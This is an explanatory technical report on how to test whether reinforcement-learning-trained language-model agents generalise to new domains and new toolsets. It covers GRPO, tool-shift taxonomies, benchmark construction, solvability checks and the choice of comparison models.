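# Testing whether RL-trained agents transfer to new domains and new tools

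## What an RL-trained agent learns and what can change after training

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Developers now use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps by calling tools and reading the results. This training needs an environment, which is a system for the tools to act on, with its own states, rules and success check. Environments are expensive to build, so teams usually train an agent on a narrow set of them and then deploy it across a much wider range, as *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes.

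*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online store using 1.18 million real Amazon listings. A typical instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that cope with rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent can type a search query or choose a button on the page, and with enough training it gets better at both. Suppose the same agent is then given a calendar and a file store, and asked to find a free hour for three colleagues and save the agenda in the right folder. How much of its training would still help? The instruction is still in English and the job still takes several steps. But there is no search page or Buy button, the new tools need dates in a fixed format and exact file paths, and a wrong call may return an error instead of another page of products.

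### The agent loop and its tools

Both jobs run on the same loop. The model receives an instruction and writes a tool call, usually after some reasoning. Software outside the model (Anthropic describes this for its Claude models) extracts the tool's name and input from that request, runs the tool and returns the result, known as an observation. The model reads everything so far and writes the next call. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write a whole attempt, or trajectory, as

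τ = {u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)}

where u is the instruction, a the action at each step and o the observation that follows. The attempt ends when the agent finishes or reaches a cap on turns, and a final check turns the trajectory into a reward between 0 and 1.

In WebShop, the check runs when the agent presses Buy. It counts how many of the requested attributes and options the product has, adds one point if the price is within the limit, and divides by the total number of requirements. It then scales the result down if the product is the wrong type. Sneakers with both requested attributes and an acceptable price, but in the wrong colour, meet three of the four requirements and earn 0.75. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as a success.

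The model receives a text definition of each tool and needs no access to the tool's code. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a page of developer documentation, gives the parts of a definition as a name, a description and a schema listing the arguments. Its example is a weather tool that requires a location and optionally takes a unit, either celsius or fahrenheit. Anthropic's software writes these definitions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. The Model Context Protocol (2024), a published standard for connecting models to tools, uses the same three fields. It also lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, so the toolset (all the tools available to the agent) can change while the agent is running.

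The harness is everything that connects the model to its task and tools: the system prompt, the tool-call format, the observation format, memory handling and the workflow. It is easy to forget because it belongs to neither the task nor the tools. WebShop has two versions of every page, full HTML for people and simplified text for models, and Yao and colleagues trained and tested all their models on the simplified text. An agent trained there has therefore never had to find a price in raw HTML, so anyone who moves it to a real website has to convert the pages to similar text or accept that the observation format changes too.

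### What the reward reinforces

Many recent studies of agents train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent tries the sneaker task four times and the check, counting only success or failure, passes two of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

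A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the actions in the two successful trajectories more likely and those in the two failed trajectories less likely. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model limit how much the model changes.

If all four attempts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update depends on how much the attempts in a group disagree, which is greatest when half of them succeed. Two popular variants of GRPO differ mainly in how they treat this disagreement. Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025),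 drops the division by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5 in the example, and DAPO discards groups in which all attempts agree. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, where their 8-billion-parameter model started near zero and stayed there even after extensive RL.

For agents, every action in a trajectory gets the same advantage. A pointless click in a successful attempt gets the same +1 as the query that found the right shoes. Over many groups this noise should mostly cancel, since pointless clicks also occur in failed attempts. A habit that works in this particular store does not cancel, because it is correlated with success throughout training. The advantage calculation does not distinguish it from a habit that would work anywhere, such as checking the result of a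 call before making the next one.

Yao and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2022, when they applied an older RL method to a WebShop agent that had first learned from human shoppers. RL raised the average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the success rate fell slightly, from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent's trajectories became about half as long, it opened fewer products, and its score for picking the right options (size, colour and so on) fell from 45.2 to 38.9. They called the new behaviour greedier. My sneaker arithmetic suggests why this behaviour might raise the average score, since a near miss in WebShop still gets most of the reward. In a task like booking a meeting, choosing the wrong day would get no credit.

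Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains a model to imitate example trajectories. Yao and colleagues, for example, used 1,012 human demonstrations to teach their agent which button a person would click next. *DeepSeekMath* puts SFT and GRPO into one formula, in which each update is a weight multiplied by the direction that makes a given output more likely. In SFT, the weight is always 1 and the outputs come from a fixed dataset. GRPO samples outputs from the current model and uses a weight that depends on the advantage, which can be negative. An RL model therefore trains on situations it got into itself, including bad ones, while an SFT model trains on situations the demonstrator got into.

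Developers often combine the two. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was trained on a first set of example conversations, then with RL, then with another round of SFT, then with RL again. An "RL-trained" model can therefore have learned a good deal through imitation. Finding out what the RL contributed requires comparing the model with the base model, meaning the version from just before the RL under test.

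### How far from the training tasks?

The mildest test of generalisation, called in-domain testing, uses new tasks in the same environment. Yao and colleagues randomly split their 12,087 instructions into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. In testing, the agent must find products it has not had to find before, but in the same store and with the same search engine and buttons.

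A more demanding test keeps the environment the same and raises the difficulty. Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks in each of five environments into easy and hard according to how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them in eight tries before any RL. They then trained on one group and tested on both. Transfer was strong. Training on easy WebShop tasks alone added 60 points on the hard ones, although both groups were shopping tasks.

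In the calendar case, both the environment and the tools are new. Testing in environments that played no part in training is called out-of-domain (OOD) testing. Liu and colleagues require that the training and test environments do not overlap at all, and they have in mind a move to "substantially different tools, states, or goals". The change can be drastic, as when an agent goes from WebShop to BabyAI, a grid-world simulator in Xi and colleagues' set, and has to use commands such as turn left, move forward and pickup instead of search and click.

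Papers differ on what counts as out-of-domain. Liu and colleagues count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay, or the reverse, as in-domain. *DeepSeekMath* trained with RL on questions related to two mathematics benchmarks and called all the other benchmarks out-of-domain, though they also tested mathematics. So a claim that RL "generalises out of domain" means little unless the reader knows what changed between training and testing, and in particular whether the tools changed.

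Success on new tasks in the old environment is weak evidence that an agent will succeed in a new one, because everything it has learned about the old environment still holds there. Suppose it has learned that options must be clicked before Buy, that short queries suit this search engine, and that buying early rarely lowers the reward much. These habits earn reward on the 500 held-out instructions as they did in training. An agent that has learned to plan and check its work may therefore get the same score as one that has only learned the store, and a random split of the tasks will not distinguish them. Yao and colleagues suggested splitting by product category as a harder test, which would test transfer to new products but keep the same interface.

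What the agent learned about the store is useless at best in the calendar, and it can do harm if the agent keeps acting as though the store's rules held. Xi and colleagues found mostly modest gains in unfamiliar environments. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues saw scores in unfamiliar environments fall while in-domain scores rose. They also note that much of the published evidence for generalisation from RL is in-domain.

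### Earlier tests of generalisation

RL researchers had this problem well before language models. An agent trained and tested on the same video game levels can score well by remembering them, and the obvious remedy is to hold some levels back for testing. The problem was harder to ignore in robotics, where a robot trained in simulation has to work in a real room. Liu and colleagues describe work from 2017 onwards that varied the simulator's background textures, object properties, lighting or physics during training so that the policy might also work in the real world. Later work on agents that learn from images added distracting detail for the same reason. Yao and colleagues tested transfer on the web by running their WebShop agents on the real Amazon and eBay. On 100 instructions, the RL agent succeeded 25% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, not far below its rate in the simulator. The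 products and the search engine were new to it, but it could still use the same search and choose actions.

The best-known claim about language models comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on two tasks, then tested it with a rule changed in each. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the street-navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to say left or right in the test. RL and SFT started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation.

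| Score under the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text (accuracy per step) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images (accuracy per step) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The direction is the same in all four rows, and the collapse of SFT in navigation is clear. The title still overstates the results, because after RL the model failed about 85% of the card hands under the new rule. The RL runs also began from a model that had already had some SFT. Without it, every attempt at RL on the text card game failed because the model's rambling answers produced no useful reward. RL also could not repair performance under the changed rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. The gains depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback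 from an automatic checker. Under the new card rule, RL added about half a point with one round of checking and about six points with ten. A later paper on models of this type, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), accepts the gap and tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT data, which hints that some of the difference may come from the examples and not the method.

Chu and colleagues did not make their claim about tool use. Their card game has no tools to call. The navigation test comes closer, since both the action words and their meanings changed, but the task was still to follow a route through streets, and the model chose from a few directions. Neither experiment required a model to read the description of an unfamiliar tool and fill in its arguments.

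## How a change of domain differs from a change of tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, make the same complaint about Chu and colleagues' experiments and introduce a test in which the agent does use tools. The agent answers questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, which look up coordinates, phone numbers, districts and categories and calculate distances and ticket prices. Place names and phone numbers are random strings, so the model cannot answer from memory, and the training and test databases do not overlap. Because Lv and colleagues control the whole sandbox, they can change one part without changing the rest.

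### Defining the two shifts

Let P stand for the tasks an agent meets, including the data behind them and the check for success, and T for its toolset. Each tool in T has a specification, which the model reads, and a behaviour, meaning what a call does and returns. Training happens under one pair, (P₀, T₀), and a test can depart from it in three ways:

- Domain shift, (P₁, T₀): the subject matter, goals or data of the tasks change and the tools stay the same.
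- Tool shift, (P₀, T₁): the tasks stay the same and the names, descriptions, arguments, behaviour or selection of the tools change.
- Joint shift, (P₁, T₁): both change.

An agent trained to book meetings faces a domain shift when it has to book operating theatres through the same calendar tools. It faces a tool shift when its task is still to book meetings but the company has switched to another calendar supplier. New instructions of the kind used in training involve neither shift. The harness has to stay the same in every test, because changing it could also change the score.

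Lv and colleagues divide these changes more finely, by parts of the agent loop. They describe an agent as ⟨Q, A, O, π⟩, where Q is the set of user queries, A the tools, O the observations and π the policy, the model's rule for choosing its next call. A query shift (ΔQ) makes the same request vaguer or adds irrelevant background. An action shift (ΔA) renames, redefines or reorganises the tools. An observation shift (ΔO) changes what a call returns, which may be an error, nothing, or plain text instead of structured data. A domain shift (ΔD) changes all three at once but keeps the problem's underlying structure.

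These four shifts only partly match the distinction between domain and tools. ΔA is a tool shift, and so is most of ΔO, because what a tool returns is part of its behaviour. ΔQ is neither a domain shift nor a tool shift, at least as Lv and colleagues test it, because the user still wants the same thing from the same data. Their ΔD is what this report calls a joint shift, because the tools change along with the subject.

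The loop also explains why a small change can do a lot of damage. Every call and its result enter the history h, on which all later calls depend:

h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)

Say a user gives a phone number and wants the coordinates of the place. The agent has to look up the name behind the number, then the coordinates for that name. If it gets the wrong name, the second call returns the coordinates of the wrong place without an error message.

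Tasks in this sandbox take from one to six steps. Suppose a tool shift lowers the chance of a correct call at each step from 95% to 90%, and one wrong call makes the whole task fail. Success on one-step tasks falls by five points, but success on six-step tasks falls from about 74% to 53%. The real drop could be smaller, because agents sometimes notice an error and recover. It could also be larger, if one bad result makes the next mistake more likely. In both cases, a drop on long tasks is partly due to their length.

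### Tool changes from shallow to deep

| Change | Example | What the agent can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed tool | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong`, or just `Tool_c3d8` | Everything except the name |
| Changed argument format | A calendar that accepted "3 May" now requires "2026-05-03" | The tool's purpose and its place in the plan |
| Familiar name, new behaviour | The adult-ticket tool multiplies the full price by 0.1, where it used to multiply by 0.5 | The name and the arguments |
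| Merged or split tools | `get_tel_by_name` replaces two calls, from name to coordinates and from coordinates to phone number | The information available, but not the steps |
| Reversed dependency | A phone number used to lead to a name, and now a name leads to a phone number | The kinds of information, but not their order |
| Wholly new tool | A second object detector joins the tools for analysing satellite images | The old tools, which may not be enough |
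| Extra irrelevant tools | A currency converter and a weather tool appear beside the calendar tools | Every tool the task needs |

Most of these examples come from Lv and colleagues, but the calendar ones are invented. Renaming and reformatting change only the specification. The ticket tool's behaviour changes too, and merging or reversing tools invalidates the plan that connects them. Extra tools do not really belong on a scale of depth, because everything the agent learned remains true, although the agent has more ways to choose wrongly.

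To test the argument format, Lv and colleagues switched the keyword under which a call lists its arguments between `args` and `arguments`. This differs slightly from the calendar example. The switch affects every tool in the same way, so it is arguably a change to the harness.

They also built a trap that combines two of the changes. The tool `get_adult_cost_by_name` kept its name, but its new description limited it to service fees, and ticket prices now came from a tool called `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`. An agent looking up a ticket price calls the wrong tool if it relies on the familiar name instead of reading the descriptions.

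The depth of a change is at best a rough guide to its difficulty. It fits the RL agent of Lv and colleagues, which handled renaming far better than reversed dependencies. But an agent can fail completely with a new tool even when the tool needs no new plan. *WeaveAgent* (2026) describes an agent that directs questions about satellite images to the right analysis tool. Training covered two tools, and 62 test questions needed a third, whose description was in the agent's catalogue. Three trained versions of the agent chose it for none of these questions, and one of them sent 48 to the detector it had been trained to use. Training on only two tools, though, gives an agent little incentive to use the rest of the catalogue.

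### The four-cell grid

Crossing the two shifts gives four kinds of test:

| | Tools from training | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Training domain | WebShop's 500 held-out instructions | WebShop with its actions renamed |
| New domain | An agent that learned to use Python on mathematics, tested on biology | AppWorld tasks that need Amazon or Gmail, after training on other apps |

The renamed WebShop comes from *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which changed the action names in 16 environments but not the tasks, the observations or the effect of any action. One version used synonyms and another used meaningless symbols, and both described in full what each action does. A 14-billion-parameter agent trained by SFT scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. An off-the-shelf GPT-5-mini lost only two points with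 synonyms but fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, so the symbols may make shopping harder for any model. The synonym result is therefore stronger evidence that the trained agent had learned names. However, that agent was trained by imitation, and an RL agent might behave differently.

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They then tested it with the same interpreter on questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports a similar test of transfer from mathematics to science and programming.

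AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday apps with 473 functions for an agent to call. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used its official split, in which none of the 90 training tasks needs Amazon or Gmail. Of the test tasks, 168 use only the other apps and 417 need at least one function from the two held-out apps. Some of the 417 are only partly new. In one, the agent has to replace an attachment in a Gmail draft with a photo from the user's file system, which is not a held-out app. The agent also writes Python and looks up documentation just as it did in training. The move from WebShop to BabyAI is a far bigger change but belongs in the same cell, because the grid doesn't measure the size of a change.

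The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) sorts tool-use methods by whether they were tested on familiar data, new tasks, new tools or new environments. The label "new environment" doesn't show whether the tools also changed, though they usually did.

### Why two cells are often empty

A tool works only on the kind of state its developer designed it for. ALFWorld, one of the environments Gu and colleagues used, simulates household chores. Its actions move the agent around a home and handle objects there, so they can't be used to book a flight, for example. Testing an ALFWorld-trained agent in a new domain with its old tools is therefore nearly impossible.

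Testing an agent with new tools in its old domain is possible but laborious, because someone has to write a second set of tools and make sure that every task can still be solved with them. Using another existing benchmark is much easier, and most published OOD tests do that, but it changes the domain and the tools at once. If an agent then scores 60% in its training environment and 35% in the new one, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it misunderstood the tools or the domain.

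Generic tools avoid the first problem. A code interpreter accepts any program, a search engine any query and a shell any command, so the tool can stay the same while the subject matter of its input changes. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent uses Python to calculate the equilibrium pressures of a gas reaction. The agent still has to write a quite different program for the new domain, though, and may fail because it doesn't know enough chemistry, even if it uses the interpreter perfectly. Many philosophy questions need no Python, so an improvement on those may come from better reasoning and have little to do with the tool. In their theory, Chen and colleagues count only questions that require the tool, and a test of tool transfer should probably do the same.

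A structurally matched environment is another way to fill the gaps. Lv and colleagues moved their agent from geography to medicine by giving each of the 12 tools a counterpart. The tool that found a place's coordinates now finds a medical facility's, `caller_id_lookup` becomes `lookup_facility_by_hotline`, and the price of a child's ticket becomes the price of a vaccine. Queries, tools and observations all change, but the chain of lookups that solves a task stays the same, so a failure cannot be due to a new kind of plan. Domain and tools still change together, though the shift is fairly gentle because the agent is still finding places and prices. The matching also makes the missing cells easy to build. A tool that turns a name into coordinates works as well for a clinic as for a restaurant, so a tester could keep the old tools and change only the data and the questions.

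### How new is a new tool?

*AutoTool* (2025) tested a single agent with new tools in both familiar and new domains. Restricting the agent to 886 tools it had not seen in training, out of a full set of 1,346, lowered its performance by less than 2% on a mathematics competition and on a set of multi-step factual questions. A second test used the unseen tools on programming and medical benchmarks outside the training data. "Unseen" means only that these exact tools were absent from training, so some of the 886 could be near copies of tools that were present.

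Comparing tools' documentation is one way to check how unfamiliar a test tool is. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, which introduces a training method called ToolMaster and tests it on ToolHop, a benchmark of multi-step questions. They turned each tool's documentation into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They then used the dot product to score each ToolHop tool's similarity to the training tools, and sorted the ToolHop tools into low, medium and high similarity groups of roughly equal size. A question counts as unfamiliar if it needs at least one tool from the low group, and familiar if all its tools are in the high group.

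*Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning* (2026) puts a similar idea into a theorem:

E[Err_unseen] ≤ E[Err_proxy] + C(δ + ε)

Err_proxy is the error on the closest training tool. The proof goes from an unseen tool to the nearest point in the region covered by training tools, a distance of at most δ, and from there to an actual training tool, at most ε away. A larger ε means the training tools cover the region more thinly. The constant C limits how much the error can grow per unit of distance.

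The weak point is C, because the bound is useful only if tools with similar descriptions need similar handling. The ticket tool is a counterexample. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 in its documentation probably barely changes the vector, but an agent that applies the old rule gets every price wrong. Renaming a tool `Tool_c3d8` may change the vector more, even though the tool works exactly as before. The similarity measure also can't reflect anything the documentation leaves out.

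Fang and colleagues instead group tools by what they do. Amazon's `search_products` and Spotify's `search_songs` belong to different domains, but both are search tools. A language model sorted 463 AppWorld functions into 14 classes, such as listing items, sending messages and transferring money, and sorted 4,545 tools from a second benchmark, FTRL, into nine. It labelled each tool's domain separately. Three people checked all the AppWorld labels and 200 of the FTRL labels. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.86 for AppWorld and 0.83 for FTRL.

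These labels let a tester distinguish a new tool with a familiar function from a tool whose function is also new. Fang and colleagues tested both cases on FTRL. Their main test held out five subject areas, including health and sport, but the areas left in training covered the same functions. In another test, they removed three whole classes of function (calculating, analysing and identifying) from training.

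The classes are broad, with an average of 33 functions each in AppWorld and 505 tools each in FTRL, and they don't account for the conditions under which a tool works. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, the agent tries to add gift wrapping to earphones and gets an error because the earphones are not yet in the cart. It then tries to place the order and fails again because it needs the identifiers of a saved payment card and address. Knowing that a tool places orders does not help with either problem. The categories people agree on may also differ from the model's. After ordinary GRPO training, Fang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of tool calls clustered mainly by app, with calls of the same function far apart.

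Both measures compare a tool only with the tools used in post-training, so a tool that is new to the RL run can already be familiar to the model from pretraining. For example, a model may have read a lot about Amazon and Gmail during pretraining. Fang and colleagues suspect something similar of the commercial models they tested, some of which did well on AppWorld's familiar apps without any training on the benchmark.

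## Building a test that separates the two changes

A tester usually can't find out what was in a model's pretraining data, but can control nearly everything after that. The test should fill all four cells of the grid with tasks that differ only in their domain or their tools, so that a drop in the score can be attributed to one or the other. It helps to settle the choices below in writing before running anything, because several of them are easy to adjust to get a preferred result once the scores are in.

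### The claim and the training record

The test starts from a specific claim about what the agent should be able to do after deployment, because "the agent generalises" is too vague to test. "An agent trained on one supplier's calendar will book meetings just as well through another's" is a claim about tool shift, so the most important cell is the old domain with new tools. If the claim is about booking operating theatres through the same calendar, the most important cell is the new domain with the old tools.

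The claim should also state which tool changes are expected. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) includes among routine changes registries that combine tools from different servers and providers that revise their schemas. A test for these changes should start by adding extra tools and changing arguments. Replacing every tool name with a random string is a good diagnostic, but few providers will make that change.

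The next step is to list everything the model was exposed to in post-training: tasks, databases, tool definitions, system prompts, call format and harness. The list has to include any SFT before the RL. If the SFT demonstrations covered fifty tools and the RL run used only ten of them, the other forty are not new, although a paper that describes only its RL data might count them as new.

The wording of the prompts also belongs on the list, and it is safest to use the same instruction templates in all four cells. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes RL agents that chose tools by superficial cues in the prompt instead of by what the task needed. In small controlled datasets, the effect grew with the correlation between cue and task, and largely disappeared when the correlation was below about 80%. Suppose nearly every training task that needs the calendar begins with "Check my diary". If the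 tester rewrites the instructions while replacing the calendar, the agent may fail because the phrase is missing.

### Filling the four cells

The cleanest method is to build two toolsets and two databases that fit together in any combination. The sandbox of Lv and colleagues suits this well because its tools are Python functions over a local database:

| | Original 12 tools | Rebuilt tools |
|---|---|---|
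| Places in Beijing | New questions about places that training never used | The same questions, data and answers |
| Medical facilities | New questions and data, with every tool definition unchanged | The same medical questions, data and answers |

Each row uses one set of questions, so the tester can compare the toolsets question by question. The two rows can't share questions, but the tester can match their distributions of task lengths, as Lv and colleagues did for their training and test sets.

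**Same domain, new tools.** A tester can rename tools without changing how they work. Tajdini and colleagues place an adapter between the model and its tools, which shows the model `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)` in place of `forecast(city, date)` and translates each call back. The same method works with any set of names. The adapter has to cover every mention of a tool, including those in the user's request and in earlier turns. Error messages and other tools' descriptions are also worth searching for the old names. Lv and colleagues renamed one tool at a time, which shows whether a single tool causes a drop in performance.

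Tajdini and colleagues also shuffle the order of the tools and give each one a "degraded twin", a copy whose description calls it slower or deprecated, or whose schema replaces a necessary argument with an unrelated one. Shuffling exposes an agent that picks tools by their position in the list. Testers need to decide in advance whether calling a twin counts as a failure, because an agent that calls the slower forecast tool may still get the right forecast and pass a check on the final answer.

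Rewriting tool descriptions is risky because a better description can raise the score by itself. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, changed only the descriptions and raised GPT-4.1's success on multi-step requests from 33.5% to 44.6%. In one of their examples, a tool looks up the year a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, the agent enters "Law of Universal Gravitation" under the original description, but enters *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and gets the answer when the description specifies the full title.

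The new descriptions should therefore be about as informative as the old ones. Guo and colleagues identify five kinds of useful information that can serve as a checklist: when to use the tool, which other tools it depends on, what it returns, which values its arguments accept, and which arguments go together. The old descriptions should not be improved to match the new ones, because the agent trained on them as they were.

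Splitting or merging tools means writing new functions, and the success check must work with both versions. A check that looks for a call to `create_event` will fail an agent that made the same booking through a new tool, so the check should inspect the database instead. SynthAPI, an Apple pipeline used in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), is convenient for this test. A language model writes simulated apps, with their tools, databases and tasks. Every tool accesses the database through the same four functions (create, read, update and delete), which log each operation, so a second toolset built on them produces a log in the same form. SynthAPI's checks may also call an app's tools, so the tester must keep the original tools available to the check while hiding them from the agent.

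To test a new domain with the same tools, the tester loads a different database and leaves the tool definitions unchanged. This works only if the definitions remain true. For example, the description of `get_child_cost_by_name` refers to a discounted child's ticket, so it would be false if the tool were used for vaccines. Correcting the description would be a tool shift, so it is better to drop the tasks that need that tool.

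The system prompt causes the same problem. Lv and colleagues' prompt introduces the model as a geographic information assistant. To test that agent in medicine, a tester could write a neutral prompt and use it in all four cells, though the baseline score may then differ a little from the score in training.

The two domains should also have similar amounts of data, because more records make the right one harder to find in any domain. SynthAPI builds each starting database from the records the task needs, a median of 59 rows, and then adds batches of irrelevant records. Adding similar batches to both domains keeps the search about equally hard.

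With a generic tool such as a code interpreter, there is no database to swap and only the questions change.

### Proving that every task is still solvable

A changed task may be impossible, and an impossible task looks exactly like a failure to transfer. Szot and colleagues guard against this with a reference program, π*, that solves the task. For a starting database Db⁰ and a check v, they keep a task only if

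v(Db⁰) = 0 and v(Exec(π*, Db⁰)) = 1

The check has to fail before the program runs, which removes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. It also has to pass afterwards. Since the program may change the database only through the public tools, a pass shows that those tools can produce the required result.

This proof has a gap because the language model that writes the program can read the whole database. It can put a payment card's identifier directly in the code, while the agent has to look it up. If no tool lists the saved cards, the reference program passes but the agent can't complete the task. For a transfer test, the program should start from the instruction alone and get every other value through tool calls.

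Lv and colleagues build each task backwards from its solution, sampling a starting fact, a chain of tools and an answer, and then having a language model turn these into a question. This guarantees a solution with the original tools, but the tester must work out a new chain for every rebuilt toolset. In the original tools, a name leads to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to a name. If the tester reverses only the last link, an agent that has a phone number and needs coordinates has no way to get them. If the tester reverses all three, the circle runs the other way and the task is solvable again.

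A strong model that sees only what the agent sees can provide further evidence that a task is solvable. To collect demonstrations, Szot and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 up to four attempts at each task and discarded the tasks it never solved. In a test, this filter would remove difficult tasks along with impossible ones, and it might remove more under one toolset than the other. A task that fails the filter with one toolset should therefore be removed from both cells in its row.

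### Splitting the tools and checking for overlap

Renaming old tools tests one kind of tool shift. To support a claim about wholly new tools, the tester must hold some tools out of training. Testers commonly split the tools between training and testing in one of three ways.

Splitting by tool takes the least work and gives the largest test set. Guo and colleagues started with 5,576 working tools from real web services. They held out the 4,585 that appear as candidates in their test benchmark and trained on the other 991. This split suits a claim about a catalogue that gains a few tools every week. But it can put one function of a weather service in training and another in the test set, even though the two share an argument format and have much the same documentation.

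A split by app keeps such related tasks together. Szot and colleagues made a test set from four new apps with 25 tasks each, so the tools, the database structure and the tasks were all new. This kind of test suits an agent whose customers will connect their own services. The new apps may still resemble the old ones, because the same language model wrote both sets from the same eight categories, such as shopping and fitness. Szot and colleagues therefore describe this as generalisation within the training distribution.

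A split by function is the strictest, and it needs labels for what each tool does. Fang and colleagues used one in their FTRL test, removing all calculating, analysing and identifying tools from training. This split suits a claim that the agent can carry out kinds of operation it has never practised, but the training set may lose some useful kinds of task entirely.

None of these splits guarantees that a held-out tool is new. In Lv and colleagues' toolset, `get_adult_cost_by_name` multiplies the full price by 0.5 and `get_child_cost_by_name` multiplies it by 0.2. Holding out the child tool would technically make it unseen, but an agent that knows the adult tool would have very little left to learn.

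An audit for such near-twins can start with the documentation. The tester compares each held-out tool with every tool from RL and SFT, using embeddings if the catalogue is large, and picks out the closest matches. Comparing arguments and return types catches some copies with different wording. If the tools run locally, calling both with the same inputs is better still. The adult and child prices would differ by a constant factor of 2.5, which gives the relationship away. Someone should then read the closest pairs to confirm that they really are twins. Near-twins can move to the training side, or stay in the test as a separate group with its own score. (In a renaming test every tool is a twin on purpose, so this audit doesn't apply.)

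Tasks and data need a similar check, which is easier with separate databases and random names, as in Lv and colleagues' sandbox.

### Fixing the run settings

Szot and colleagues showed that the harness can stay the same even across benchmarks with completely different tools. Their agent always has four functions, which list apps, list an app's tools, read a tool's documentation and finish the task (`complete_task`). Each benchmark puts its own tools behind this interface, and the agent calls them by writing Python.

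The turn limit should be well above the longest reference solution in any cell. Merging tools shortens a task and splitting them lengthens it, so a tight limit will penalise split tools even if the agent understands them perfectly. The rule for finishing also affects scores. In SynthAPI, an agent that reaches the limit of 32 steps without calling `complete_task` fails, even if the database is already correct.

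Lv and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, so the model always chooses its most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness. Szot and colleagues used the models' default sampling settings and averaged four trials per task. Repeated trials take more compute but are more informative about a product that will run with those settings. Either choice is defensible if it is the same for every model and cell.

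### Choosing the comparison models

| Comparison model | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Base model | The changed tasks are harder or easier for any model |
| SFT on the same tasks | Any training on these tasks would transfer as well as RL |
| RL on unmodified tools | Ordinary RL would do as well as RL with varied tools |
| Model trained directly on the changed tasks | A model of this size can't learn the changed tasks |

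The base model needs to run in all four cells, because changing the domain or the tools can change a task's difficulty even if the task stays solvable. Gu and colleagues show this in ALFWorld, although they trained their agent with SFT. Before training, Qwen3-14B scored 50.5 with the original action names and 45 with meaningless symbols. After training, it scored 55 and 36. The trained model lost 19 points, but the untrained model also lost 5.5, so not all of the drop can be attributed to what the agent learned in training. Comparing with the base model also accounts for tools the agent knew from pretraining, since the base model knows them too.

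Comparing an RL model with an SFT model is fair only if both had similar opportunities to learn. Lv and colleagues started both methods from the same 7-billion-parameter model, used comparable computing budgets and trained until each had converged in the original environment. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of attempts used in training. The SFT model went through 12,800 recorded trajectories three times, and the RL model made 128 new attempts in each of 300 updates, which gives 38,400 in both cases. This does not equalise the computation, because the RL model also had to generate its attempts.

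The third comparison matters when the claim is about a training method that varies the tools. Tajdini and colleagues compare four models: the base model, one with ordinary RL, one with RL on altered toolsets, and one that adds their own method, which penalises the model for treating equivalent tools differently. The third model is needed to tell whether a benefit came from the penalty or from the variety of tools. Their method also uses the renaming adapter at test time. A tester who copies it should run the ordinary RL model behind the adapter as well, because hiding the original names may help by itself.

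Bai and colleagues' method shows the model each task twice, under two different harnesses. To separate the effect of varying the harness from that of repeating the task, they trained another control model that saw each task twice under the same harness.

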